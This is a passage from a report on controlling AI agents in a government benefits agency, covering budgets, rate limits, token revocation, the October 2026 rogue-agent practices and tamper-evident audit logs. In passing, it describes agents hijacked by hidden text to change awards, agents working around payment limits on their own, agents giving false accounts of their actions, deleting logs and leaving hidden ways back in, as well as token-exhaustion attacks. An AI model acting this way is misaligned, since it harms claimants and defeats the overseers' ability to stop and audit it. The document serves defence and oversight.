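| Levels of delegation | Runs with 3 delegations per agent | Runs if every delegated task runs twice |
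|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 13 | 43 |
| 3 | 40 | 259 |
| 4 | 121 | 1,555 |

The total rises almost thirteenfold because the doubling repeats at every level, so each of the 81 tasks at the bottom runs 16 times. At two cents a run, a claim that should cost $2.42 costs $31.10, and an agency that handles 2,000 claims a day spends $62,200 a day instead of $4,840. A real flaw would probably duplicate only some of the tasks, so the increase would be smaller.

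When two agents keep handing the same task back and forth, the number of runs grows more slowly, since each handover adds only one. But the loop has no natural end and may run all weekend before anybody notices.

### Why rate limits miss expensive requests

A rate limit caps how many requests a user can send in a given time. It controls spending well when requests cost about the same. Suppose the agency allows each claimant 20 requests an hour and a normal request costs one cent. Each claimant should then cost the agency at most 20 cents an hour. If someone makes each request cost 300 times as much, 20 requests cost $60 without exceeding the rate limit.

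Limiting the length of each model output doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues capped every output at 16,384 text tokens, but the attack got around the cap by spreading the waste over several calls. The agency has to count everything a task consumes across all calls and agents.

Even a cap on the whole task limits the damage without stopping the attack. When Zhou and colleagues capped total text tokens and tool calls, the attack still worked against most models and used as much of the allowance as it could. A cap set at 50 times normal usage may therefore let an attacker use that much, so the cap needs to be close to what that type of task usually requires.

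### Budgets that agents share

Delegation makes a cap harder to enforce. If every agent receives its own budget of 50,000 text tokens, the 121 runs in the example can use about 6 million in total, and the 1,555 runs about 78 million. If the agents share the first agent's budget, the total stays at 50,000 however many runs there are.

The earlier rule that each grant must be a subset of the one before it doesn't prevent overspending. Two agents could each receive 40,000 from a budget of 50,000, so that each grant is within the budget but their total exceeds it. Spending uses up money, whereas reading a record doesn't use up the permission to read it, so budgets also need a limit on their total. *Agent Contracts* (2026) states this limit as b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ B, where B is an agent's budget and b₁, b₂ and so on are the budgets it gives its helpers.

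In 50 trials with three agents, the system in *Agent Contracts* never allocated more than the total budget, but one agent used 56,000 text tokens against a budget of 40,000 before the system halted it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that this kind of overrun is possible because the monitor checks only between actions, so a single call can exceed the budget before anyone knows how much it used. It also covers duplicate messages and program crashes, which may lead a carelessly designed system to issue the same shared budget again.

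*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that deals with both problems. All calls to models and tools go through a gateway that the agent cannot bypass. Before each model call, the gateway calculates the call's maximum cost and reserves that amount. If the budget is too small, the gateway blocks the call. After the call, it deducts the actual cost and returns the rest. Each subtask gets only one budget, based on what normal runs needed, and retrying the subtask or renaming the agent does not provide another.

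They tested the design on simulated customer service tasks, such as airline and telecom requests. Without an attack, it completed 76% of tasks on one model, the same as an agent without budgets, and used about as much text. The table shows that model's results against the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Text tokens without budgets | Saving with budgets | Tasks completed, without and with budgets |
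|---|---|---|---|
| One tool result padded with a very long repetitive text | 912,800 | 76.9% | 3 percentage points lower with budgets |
| Padding added to the agent's working text up to four times | 274,700 | 22.5% | 57% and 43% |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 5.1% | 43% and 48% |

Four false errors waste little, so the small saving in the last row is weak evidence about runaway loops. The second row is more worrying for a public service, because the budget saved money but fewer people would have got what they asked for.

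Chen and colleagues set aside 10% of the total budget for interrupted subtasks and allowed at most three recovery attempts per task. Under attack, the agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with this reserve and 21% to 31% without it. A strict budget on its own can help an attacker who wants to stop the service, because the attacker only has to use up the budget.

The design assumes that the gateway is secure. It also assumes that the agency can divide each task into fixed subtasks and check in its own records that each is complete, which is fairly realistic for a benefits claim but not for an open-ended fraud investigation.

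### Limits on depth, quotas and circuit breakers

A depth limit is the simplest protection against runaway delegation. If the agency allows two levels of delegation instead of four, the flaw that runs every task twice produces 43 runs instead of 1,555. Time limits stop loops that a depth limit does not, such as two agents passing the same task back and forth. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends interrupting long-running tasks. Chen and colleagues stopped any task after 35 minutes and any single tool call after two minutes.

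A quota limits what one principal can use over a longer period, such as a day. The benefits agency could set one for each claimant, caseworker and agent. If one claimant's padded letters use up her quota, the agent can still work on everybody else's claims. If the whole service had only a single monthly budget, she could use it up and stop work on every claim. Lazer and colleagues note that tying quotas to authenticated principals improves accountability but takes more work to manage. A quota for each agent works only if agents do not share credentials.

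Circuit breakers halt an agent when its behaviour matches a warning pattern, even if it has budget left. In the *Bounded Autonomy* design, these patterns include identical calls, a recurring error, and a series of actions that change no records. Lazer and colleagues point out that circuit breakers keep a service available but leave tasks unfinished.

An attacker might trip a circuit breaker on purpose, so the agency should make it stop as little as possible, ideally one claim at first and the whole agent only if the pattern appears across many claims. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people by default. For the benefits agency, that should mean it keeps paying the existing award on a halted claim while a caseworker reviews the change.

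### When outside agents flood a public service

None of these experiments tested what happens when outsiders' agents overload a public service. A long form might take a claimant an evening, which discourages unnecessary claims, queries and appeals. An agent might fill it in within minutes, so the service could receive many more of them.

If 20,000 claimants each have an agent that checks their claim's status every five minutes, the portal receives 5.76 million requests a day, compared with 20,000 if each person checked once. The agency can cheaply prevent most of these requests by notifying claimants when the status changes. Staff time is harder to protect. If agents help people send 500 more appeals a week, and each takes 40 minutes to read, the agency needs another 333 hours of staff time a week, or about nine full-time employees.

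Everyone in this example may be acting in good faith. Some of the extra appeals may come from people with valid cases who would otherwise have given up. Legitimate demand can also surprise an agency, as it did with Ukraine's Diia.AI. A sudden rise in traffic is therefore weak evidence of an attack, unless the requests probe for flaws, as those from agentic offensive frameworks do.

A benefits agency generally cannot refuse a claim from someone legally entitled to make one, whereas a shop can turn away a customer who costs too much to serve. If a daily quota of 20 messages blocks a claimant's 21st, which contains a medical certificate due by midnight, she may lose money she is legally owed.

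Budgets for the agency's own agent raise the same problem. If the agency sets the budget so that 95% of normal claims fit within it, 100 of every 2,000 normal claims will exceed it without any abuse. These claims are likely to involve long medical histories or several employers, so a hard limit would mostly hurt people with complicated circumstances. Claims that exceed the budget should go to a caseworker, and the agency needs enough caseworkers to handle them.

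### Blocking, queueing or a separate channel

An agency that receives too many requests from agents could block them, put them in a queue or give them their own way in.

| Response | Advantage | Main problem | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Quickly reduces the load | Shuts out people who rely on an agent, and may catch people who don't use one | A reliable way to recognise agents |
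| Queueing | Refuses nobody | Delays everyone in the queue, including people in urgent need | A record of when each request arrived, and a way to put urgent cases first |
| Separate channel | Keeps agents' traffic away from the ordinary website and allows a quota for each claimant | Agents can ignore it and pose as people on the website | Registration of agents, proof of whom each one acts for, and money to build it |

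Blocking is the worst choice for ordinary agents. A claimant may use an agent because she is blind or reads the official language poorly, and a charity may use one to help a hundred clients from a single network address. A ban would also encourage agents to disguise themselves as people, which would make them harder to manage. The agency should reserve blocking for traffic that attacks its systems, and provide a phone number or an office for anyone it blocks by mistake.

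Queueing suits sudden surges in requests, as long as waiting doesn't cost anyone money. The agency should record when each request arrives, before it enters the queue, and use that time for every legal deadline. It can also combine duplicates, so a form that an agent sends 50 times takes up one place. Taking one request from each claimant in turn would stop a single busy agent from delaying other claimants.

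A separate channel is the better long-term answer for agents that people use regularly. The agency could accept claims there as fixed fields, confirm receipt at once so that agents need not resend them, and count requests by claimant instead of by network address. These conveniences would give agents' owners a reason to use the channel openly. But the agency should not decide these claims faster than paper ones, or people without agents would wait longer for the same benefit.

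## Why revoked agents keep their access

Quotas and budgets limit what a misbehaving agent can use, but sometimes an agency has to stop the agent altogether. In the earlier example, benefits staff disabled their agent at 9.20, but the tax agency kept answering it until 10.05. Revocation takes several steps, often in more than one organisation, and the agent can keep working until the last step is complete.

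### From the alarm to the last refused request

Suppose hidden text in a letter has hijacked the benefits agent, which is now changing awards it should leave alone.

1. A monitoring program or a member of staff notices the wrong awards and raises an alarm.
2. Somebody with the authority to stop the agent decides to do so.
3. The identity service stops issuing tokens to the agent, and the agency notifies the systems that accept them.
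4. Any system that doesn't receive or act on the notice keeps accepting the agent's last token until it expires.

The fourth step is necessary because many systems validate tokens offline. A token carries its issuer's signature and an expiry time, so the tax agency can check it without contacting the benefits agency. This check is fast and works even when the issuer's systems are down, but the token looks the same after its issuer has revoked it. Packt's *Managing tokens*, a guide to the identity software Keycloak, warns that applications may accept an unexpired token after its session has ended.

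A draft of NIST's guidance on tokens listed weak revocation among the faults that pose a serious risk to federal systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*. NIST's catalogue of security controls requires agencies to revoke tokens and limit their lifetimes, but lets each organisation define its own policy for doing so, according to myctrl.tools' *Token Management*. Agencies could therefore comply with token lifetimes as different as five minutes and eight hours.

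### How long the exposure lasts

The exposure window has three parts:

Exposure window = detection time + decision time + longest delay at any receiving system

Detection time runs from the first harmful action to the alarm, and decision time runs from the alarm to the order to stop the agent. The delays at different systems run at the same time, so only the longest one counts.

In a hypothetical case, detection takes 10 minutes and the decision to disable the agent takes another 20. The agent renewed its one-hour token just before staff disabled it, so the tax agency accepts its requests for another 60 minutes. The window is therefore 90 minutes, long enough for 10,800 calls at two per second. The table shows how much each improvement would help.

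| Arrangement | Detection (minutes) | Decision (minutes) | Longest delay (minutes) | Window (minutes) | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens | 10 | 20 | 60 | 90 | 10,800 |
| One-hour tokens, containment authorised in advance | 10 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 8,400 |
| Five-minute tokens | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 4,200 |
| Five-minute tokens, containment authorised in advance | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 1,800 |
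| One-minute tokens, containment authorised in advance | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 1,320 |
| Five-minute tokens, containment authorised in advance, faster detection | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 1,200 |

An agency can authorise containment in advance by deciding which alarms justify cutting off the agent. A program, or someone the agency has designated (as CISA advises), can then act at once. One reason to do this is that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, a warning that MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* attributes to participants in a NIST workshop.

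Five minutes is a realistic lifetime for some tokens. IETF's *Txn-Tokens* (2024), a draft standard for tokens that accompany a request through a chain of services, uses that lifetime as an example. With five-minute tokens and containment authorised in advance, detection accounts for two-thirds of the window. Cutting the lifetime to one minute would prevent only another 480 calls and require five times as many renewals.

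Ten minutes is an optimistic figure for detection. The thief who stole Drift's tokens had been exporting data for 12 days when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens, so revoking them 55 minutes sooner would have shortened the theft by about 0.3%. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that in one of two recent tests of infrastructure operators' defences, CISA's simulated attackers took over several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security team ever flagging them. The other operator caught the first intrusion and isolated it. In a separate incident, CISA found that the affected agency had never exercised its response plan and had not continuously reviewed its security alerts.

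Short token lifetimes work well against a thief who has copied a token but cannot renew it, because the thief loses access when the token expires, even if nobody has noticed the theft. They are less effective against an agent that can still renew its token, since it keeps its access until somebody stops it.

Serious harm can also happen within a short window. The Drift attacker copied Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. An agency therefore still needs to limit how much an agent can read or change, and to require approval for irreversible actions.

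### Access that outlasts the order to stop

Some systems check an agent's rights once and store the answer. In the Australian Signals Directorate's support-ticket scenario, this lets the compromised agent call sensitive account-management functions that should require a new check each time. If the organisation withdrew the agent's rights centrally, the stored "allow" decisions would still let the requests through.

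A stored decision needs its own expiry time, which adds to the delay before a revoked agent loses access. Suppose a system accepts a five-minute token seconds before it expires and stores the "allow" for 15 minutes. The agent may then keep access until about 20 minutes after the identity service issued the token.

Delegation can extend access further. Suppose the benefits agent holds a token that expires at 10.05. At 9.15 it passes a task to the fraud-checking agent, which exchanges that token for its own one-hour token, valid until 10.15. At 10.10 the fraud agent could pass the task to a third agent, whose token would last until 11.10. Staff disabled the benefits agent at 9.20, but both new tokens belong to other agents. RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, doesn't require an identity service to link the new token to the old one, or to revoke one when it revokes the other.

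Revocation also doesn't cancel work that a system has already accepted. If the benefits agent scheduled 300 payments for midnight, the payment system may send them even though it has refused the agent's requests since 9.20. As part of the shutdown, the agency has to hold the agent's pending payments and find half-finished tasks, such as a changed award with no notification letter.

Switching off the agent's computer isn't enough either. Participants in the same NIST workshop said that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach many tools and services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A copied key will also work from another machine. In October 2026, OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys for companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been exposed. Users reported unauthorised charges of up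 to $1,700 in one night, according to Lebanon24, which summarised an article sponsored by the identity security company BeyondTrust. According to the article, only the issuer can revoke such a key, and the account holder who has to request this may not know about the leak. An agency therefore needs a list of every credential its agent can use, including those that other organisations issued.

### Orphaned agents

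An orphaned agent is one that still has access after its purpose or owner is gone. Suppose the benefits agency tests an agent that sends reminders about missing documents. The pilot ends in June, and the manager who ran it moves to another department. Nobody removes the agent's scheduled task or credential, so in December the agent is still reading claim records every night.

Short-lived tokens don't solve this problem, because the identity service will issue a new five-minute token 288 times a day to any agent that still has a valid credential. No one decides to revoke that credential, so the exposure continues indefinitely. If an attacker takes over the agent, no owner will be watching for unusual behaviour.

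The agency can prevent much of this by giving the registration itself an expiry date. Each agent would have a named owner who must renew its access, for example every 90 days. If the owner left, the personnel system would notify the registry, and the agent would lose its access unless someone else took responsibility for it. An agent that does an essential job once a year could fail because its registration has lapsed, so the agency should warn the owner's team in advance and suspend the agent for a while before deleting it.

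In October 2026, NIST published ten design principles for agent identity. They state that agents' access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and that an organisation should be able to trace agents to whoever launched them. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST acknowledges today's standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

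### Ways to revoke access sooner

Short token lifetimes are the simplest control and need no connection between the issuer and the receiving systems. The professional body IDPro considers real-time, risk-based revocation ideal, but says organisations without it need a suitable token lifetime. Just-in-time credentials go further, because an idle agent holds no credentials to revoke.

Two older internet standards help an organisation revoke tokens early. RFC 7009 defines how a program asks the identity service to cancel its token. This works when the program has finished its work or its token may have leaked, but a hijacked agent won't request cancellation, so administrators need a separate way to cancel its tokens. The standard also doesn't define how the identity service sends notice of a cancellation to systems that validate tokens offline.

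RFC 7662 fills that gap through introspection. The tax agency sends the token to the identity service, which replies that the token is active or inactive, usually with its scope and expiry time. If staff have revoked the token, the next check shows it as inactive. The tax agency may store the reply to save time, but it may then take longer to detect a revocation.

Token introspection checks only whether the token is active, while a policy decision point also evaluates the request itself. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends consulting a policy decision point for every request.

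Organisations can also send each other security signals. Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, the benefits agency could send the tax agency a signed message that it had ended the agent's session. The tax agency would then refuse the agent without checking every request with the benefits agency. This works only if both agencies have agreed in advance which agent the message refers to and what the receiver will do. They also need an alarm for lost messages, because a tax agency that receives no message would otherwise assume the session is still active.

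To make a whole delegation chain revocable, the identity service can give the original task an identifier and copy that identifier into every token derived from the task. When staff revoke the identifier, every system that checks it refuses all the agents working on the task. To limit access to systems that do not check the identifier, no child token should last longer than its parent. In the earlier example, this would have ended all three agents' access by 10.05.

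| Control | Longest delay after the order to stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | The token's remaining lifetime | The agent can renew unless the identity service also blocks it |
| Introspection | The time for which the receiver stores a reply | Many extra requests to the identity service |
| Shared signals | The time to deliver and process the message | Both organisations have to support them and act on them |
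| A decision on each request | Close to zero | The service stops, or loses its protection, if the decision point fails |
| Revocation of the whole chain | As above, for every agent in the chain | Every token exchange has to preserve the identifier |

None of these is enough if an attacker has stolen the key that signs the tokens, because the attacker can make new ones. NIST cites a case in which foreign attackers did this and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). After such a theft, the issuer has to withdraw the signing key, and every receiving system has to stop trusting it. Legitimate agents with tokens signed by that key also lose access until they get new ones.

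### The cost of checking every request

Suppose a government has 500 agents that each make two calls a second. The identity service has to issue fewer than two tokens a second if tokens last five minutes, and about eight if they last one minute. If receiving systems check every request centrally, they make 1,000 checks a second. Storing each introspection reply for a minute would reduce this to about eight a second if each agent uses one token with one system. But a system can't safely reuse a decision about one claim for another.

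The larger risk is an outage. A decision service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If the payment system refuses every request during an outage, claims processing stops, but if it allows every request, a revoked agent regains its access and an attacker has a reason to cause one.

The agency can set different rules for different actions. During an outage, the payment system could refuse large awards and changes to bank accounts, while a service that only gives out office opening times keeps running. For actions in between, systems could keep a local list of revoked agents and tokens, which the identity service updates every minute. During an outage, they would use the last list they received. Revoked tokens can come off the list once they expire, which keeps it short. An agent revoked during the outage would not be on the list, so this is a compromise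 for actions with modest risks, such as reading a single claim.

### Stopping an essential service by mistake

Authorising containment in advance saves time because no person has to judge the alarm first, but this also makes false alarms more disruptive. If an agent handles 2,000 claims a day and its monitor raises a false alarm on one claim in 1,000, there will be two false alarms a day. The agency could not reasonably shut down the whole service each time.

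Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that an organisation that cannot see the extent of an AI incident may suspend far more of its systems than necessary. Containment based on authorisation, which the NIST workshop suggested, would help. The benefits agency could first remove the agent's right to change bank details, then its right to change awards, and only then its access to claims. A program or duty analyst could take the first two steps immediately, because staff can easily restore those rights. Stopping the whole service could require a second person's agreement, unless the agent was already sending money that the agency could not recover.

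The agency also has to decide what happens to claims after the shutdown. If a caseworker takes 15 minutes to process a claim by hand, 2,000 claims take 500 hours. Twenty caseworkers working seven and a half hours each can process 600. The agency should therefore choose in advance which claims go first, such as those from people with no other income, and keep paying existing awards on the rest.

CISA similarly advises operators of water, energy and other infrastructure to set targets for the services they must maintain when isolated and to prepare to return to manual operation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. AI agents pose the same problem, though the advice isn't about them. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* quotes Matthew Rogers, an industrial control expert at CISA,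 as saying of isolation plans that "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work". The benefits agency could test its own plan by revoking the agent on an ordinary morning, timing how long each system takes to refuse it, and checking whether staff can still process urgent claims.

CISA has had to do some of this itself. In May 2026 it learned that a contractor's personal GitHub account had exposed administrative keys to its government cloud. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense* that CISA took its development environment offline, revoked the responsible person's access and replaced all administrator credentials in every environment. Taking a payment system offline would do more harm, because claimants are less able to wait than developers.

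### The October 2026 practices for rogue agents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent acts outside its operator's control. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but deployers can use them too. The table is based on National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

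| Stage | Practice | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | Minimal access, single-use infrastructure, a way to stop agents quickly |
| Prepare | 2. Prepare the organisation | Drills, outside auditors, a risk assessment before each run or group of runs |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Monitoring of the model, its software, the computer and the network |
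| Detect | 4. Test and protect the monitors | Attempts to defeat the monitors, no agent access to logs |
| Respond | 5. Collect and keep evidence | Copies of the model and its environment, records of refused actions |
| Respond | 6. Stop the activity | Automatic shutdown, a pause for similar agents, revocation of credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | A rebuild from trusted copies, a replay of the incident against the new controls |
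| Report | 8. Work with affected parties | Notice, timelines and transcripts for organisations whose systems the agent compromised |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Legally required reports, then voluntary ones |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Details of the incident where appropriate |

The sixth practice covers credentials that the agent accessed, as well as its own. Under this practice, operators should also remove any ways to regain access that the agent created, such as hidden code. An agency that only disables the agent's account would miss both.

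The agencies call such an event an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the US government now uses for AI. The definition covers only uninstructed actions, meaning those that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. It includes a benefits agent that works around a payment limit by itself, but not one that raises an award because of hidden text in a letter. The BeyondTrust article objects that responders usually cannot tell these apart when an incident begins. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it need not delay containment, because the agency can revoke the agent's access before classifying the incident.

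Some of the advice suits a laboratory better than a public service. Operators should have shutdown policies for monitor failures as well as for unintended activity, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. When a monitor fails, a laboratory can stop a training run and lose some time and money, but a benefits agency that stops all claims may leave people without rent money. The agency therefore needs a backup monitor or a reduced service.

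ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices draw on existing incident-response guidance and NIST's experience of testing advanced models. They are sensible steps, but that basis doesn't show how much they would shorten an exposure window in an agency. Lawyers who advise on AI predict in National Law Review that courts, insurers and contracting parties will treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, though the practices themselves create no legal duty.

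Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Parnes is an executive at Mitiga, which sells incident-response services, so he has a commercial interest in the gap he describes. But the list supports much of his objection, because most of the steps are for the agent's operator, who has the logs and can stop the agent. An affected organisation depends on the operator to notice the incident and report it, and neither National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA mentions a deadline for telling victims. In the Medicare case, the agency found out 84 days after the intrusion. The eighth practice would have helped there only if OpenAI had detected the incident sooner and followed it promptly.

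### When another organisation runs the agent

What an agency can do depends on whether it has a contract with the operator, and whether it issued the agent's credentials.

If a contractor runs the benefits agent, the agency should issue the credentials itself and keep the power to revoke them. The agency could then cut the agent off from payments and claims even if the contractor took hours to answer a call. It would still need the contractor's help to stop the agent itself or delete the data it has already copied. The NIST workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. For an agent that changes payments, the contract could require notice within an hour, a contact who can stop the agent at any time, preserved logs and a joint shutdown test every year.

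When another public body runs the agent, the receiving agency still controls its own systems. The tax agency can block the benefits agent locally as soon as it sees suspicious queries, without waiting for the benefits agency to revoke the agent's access. It should then tell the benefits agency, because other departments may still be accepting requests from the same agent. A local block also protects the tax agency if an attacker controls the benefits agency's identity service and keeps issuing new tokens.

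An outside agent that entered through a flaw, as in the Medicare case, has no credential to revoke. The agency can take the affected page offline, publish the same information as plain files while staff repair the page, and replace any passwords or keys that the server could read. It can also ask the operator to stop the agent, preserve its records and delete copied data. But the agency shouldn't wait for a reply before closing the flaw, since the operator may not know what its agent has done.

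## How agents' actions escape the audit record

After stopping an agent, an agency has to find out what the agent did. If the benefits agent spent an hour changing awards before staff disabled it, they need to know which claims it changed, by how much and on whose instruction. The audit record may fail to tell them for four main reasons:

- It lists the action under somebody else's name.
- The action took place in a tool that the agency does not log.
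- Somebody, or the agent itself, has altered or deleted the log.
- The entry exists, but staff cannot find it among thousands of others.

Most of these failures can happen without any intent to conceal. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance warns that some AI systems have given false information about their actions, but an agency can close the gaps in its records without first deciding whether an agent meant to mislead it.

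### How the gaps arise

When an agent uses a caseworker's login, the log attributes the agent's actions to her. Giving each agent its own identity solves that problem, but delegation can again hide who was behind an action. If three agents ask a fraud-checking agent to read bank statements, its log might show 40 lookups under its own name, but not which agent requested each one or which caseworker started the task. Sharma and Shah point out that ordinary traces can record every call without showing which calls belonged to a particular delegation. They propose attaching a delegation identifier to each call.

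Tools may also run outside the system that monitors the agent. Suppose the benefits agent sends a payslip to a contractor's document-reading tool, which returns the monthly wage. The agent's log shows both steps. If the tool also passed the payslip to another company, only the contractor's records would show it, and the agency may have no right to see them.

An agent can destroy a log using valid permissions, as the guidance's patching agent did when it deleted firewall logs at an insider's request. The agent's own log may describe the deletion accurately, but the record of traffic through the firewall is gone, including any trace of what the insider did. An agency therefore has to protect every log that an agent can reach, as well as the log of the agent's own actions.

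Too much logging can also hide an action. A log of everything sent to the model repeats the same documents at every step. Suppose each claim takes 15 calls to the model and each call contains 30,000 tokens of text, at about four characters per token. The log would grow by 1.8 megabytes per claim, or 3.6 gigabytes a day for 2,000 claims. The agency could afford to store that much, but a person who spent one minute on each of the day's 30,000 calls would need 500 hours to review them. The guidance recommends storage-efficient logging, and the agency could start by storing each document once and referring to it in later entries.

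### What an entry needs to contain

An audit entry should let someone who was not present reconstruct the decision. The table shows the entry for the benefits agent's change to claim 48213. The last column lists the system that can confirm each field without relying on the agent.

| Field | Entry | What can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 118204, 9.07 | The log service |
| Person | Caseworker 2217 | The identity service |
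| Agent and version | Benefits agent 07, with the versions of its software, model and tool definitions | The agent registry and attestation records |
| Delegation chain | Caseworker 2217 to benefits agent 07, with the token ID | The identity service |
| Source of the instruction | Caseworker's request at 9.05 to update the award | The benefits system |
| Material the model had read | Payslip, claim history and tax agency reply, with a hash of each | The case file and the tax agency |
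| Tool call | Change award on claim 48213 from $410 to $455 a month, request R-90417 | The payment system |
| Authorisation decision | Allowed: the token covers this claim and the increase is below the approval threshold | The policy decision point |
| Result | Award changed to $455 | The payment system |

The recorded tool call has to include the values that determine its effect. An entry that said only "changed an award" would not help staff find and correct an overpayment. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) finds this gap in a draft IETF standard for agent authorisation. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action, but not details such as the recipient of an email.

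The log can list everything the agent read, but not which passage led it to act. If a letter contains a hidden instruction to raise the award, the entry still records the caseworker's request as the source of the agent's instructions, because that request started the task. The list of documents at least shows investigators where to look, and the hashes show whether the letter in the case file is the one the agent read.

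An agent's record of a person's approval also needs checking against the system that authorises the action. In an example Zhao invented for teaching, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the authorisation server has no record of permission to send that attachment to that recipient. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. In the benefits agency, an agent's note that the caseworker approved a payment should be treated as weak evidence unless the payment system holds her approval for the same benefit claim and amount.

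### How a hash chain reveals changes

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. The system calculates a hash for each new entry as follows:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, || joins the two end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The system stores each hash and uses it to compute the next one, so each hash depends on every entry before it. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash.

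The table shows three entries with short, invented hashes. Real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read earnings for claim 48213 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Change award from $410 to $455 | 7c1e | b942 |
| 3 | Write case note | b942 | 03fd |

Suppose somebody edits entry 2 to show $440. Anyone who recalculates its hash now gets 51aa instead of b942, which reveals the change. But a person who can rewrite the whole log can replace b942 with 51aa and recalculate the hash of entry 3, which becomes e80c. The chain is then consistent again, so it no longer reveals the edit.

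Another organisation therefore has to hold a copy of the latest hash. If the national audit office has 03fd on file, the rewritten log's final hash, e80c, will not match it. The office can also use its copy to detect the removal of entry 3, which it could not detect from the chain alone because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed authorisation system for agents, gives each log entry a number and the hash of the previous entry. Its checking program reports the first fault it finds and identifies it as a gap in the numbers, a wrong previous hash or an altered entry. The system also supplies the latest hash so that operators can store it elsewhere.

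Whom the agency has to trust depends on where it stores the hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log run in the same trust domain still requires trust in the operator. If a contractor runs the benefits agent, keeps the log and holds the only copy of the latest hash, the contractor could rewrite the log and replace the hash to match. The paper proposes recording hashes on a blockchain. A government with an independent auditor probably doesn't need one, since the agency could send the auditor a hash every hour. Someone could still rewrite entries made since the last hash was sent, so a shorter interval gives better protection.

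A hash chain cannot reveal an action that the system never logged. If the agent changed a second award between entries 2 and 3 without recording it, all three hashes would still be correct. Zhao distinguishes a log's integrity (nobody has changed its entries) from its completeness (every action has an entry). Vendors that advertise tamper-evident logs usually offer only integrity.

### Comparing the agent's log with another system's

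To find a missing entry, the agency needs a record that the agent did not write. The payment system keeps its own log of every change it makes, so the agency can compare that log with the agent's. The table shows four changes from one morning.

| Request | Agent's log | Payment system's log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-90417 | Claim 48213, $410 to $455 | Claim 48213, $410 to $455 | Match |
| R-90431 | Claim 48377, $380 to $395 | Claim 48377, $380 to $595 | Wrong amount in one log |
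| R-90440 | No entry | Claim 48502, $290 to $460 | Missing from the agent's log |
| R-90452 | Claim 48611, $510 to $525 | No entry | The change may never have happened |

The agency has to check each log against the other. It will find the omission on claim 48502 only if it starts from the payment system's log, and the unsupported entry for claim 48611 only if it starts from the agent's log. An unsupported entry may have an innocent cause, such as a request that timed out, but a claimant may still have received a letter promising money that will not arrive.

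*Hearsay* (2026) applies the same method to an agent's harness, the software that runs around the model. A separate process logs every request the harness sends to the model, and every reply, in a ledger. It chains the entries by hash and gets a timestamp for the latest one from a public service. A program then compares the ledger with the harness's own record and looks for items that appear in only one of them.

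A program should do the comparison, because readers who received the ledger answered no better than readers without it. *Hearsay* also makes exceptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message. The benefits agency would need similar exceptions, or staff would spend time investigating harmless differences.

Each request also needs an ID that appears in both logs. The token ID is not enough, because the agent can make several changes with one token. Accurate clocks help too. If the two systems' clocks differ by three minutes, an investigator may put events in the wrong order.

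This method works only for actions that pass through the system being compared. An agency that matched every payment could still miss its agent emailing claim records to an outside address, unless it also compared the mail system's log. Zhao therefore asks for an independent record that every relevant action must reach, but accepts that even this cannot prove that no action bypassed all the recorded paths. If a storage migration loses an hour of the independent log, for instance, auditors should report that they cannot tell whether any actions are missing from the audit record for that hour.

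Matching logs do not show that the agent's action was right. If hidden text leads the agent to raise an award to $900 and both logs record $900, comparing them will not reveal the problem.

### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents in parts of the network where they cannot write to logs. The agents' activity must still be logged, so a separate service should receive it, add the time and an entry number, and offer no way to edit or delete earlier entries. The payment system and the tax agency should send their logs to storage that the benefits agent has no credentials to access.

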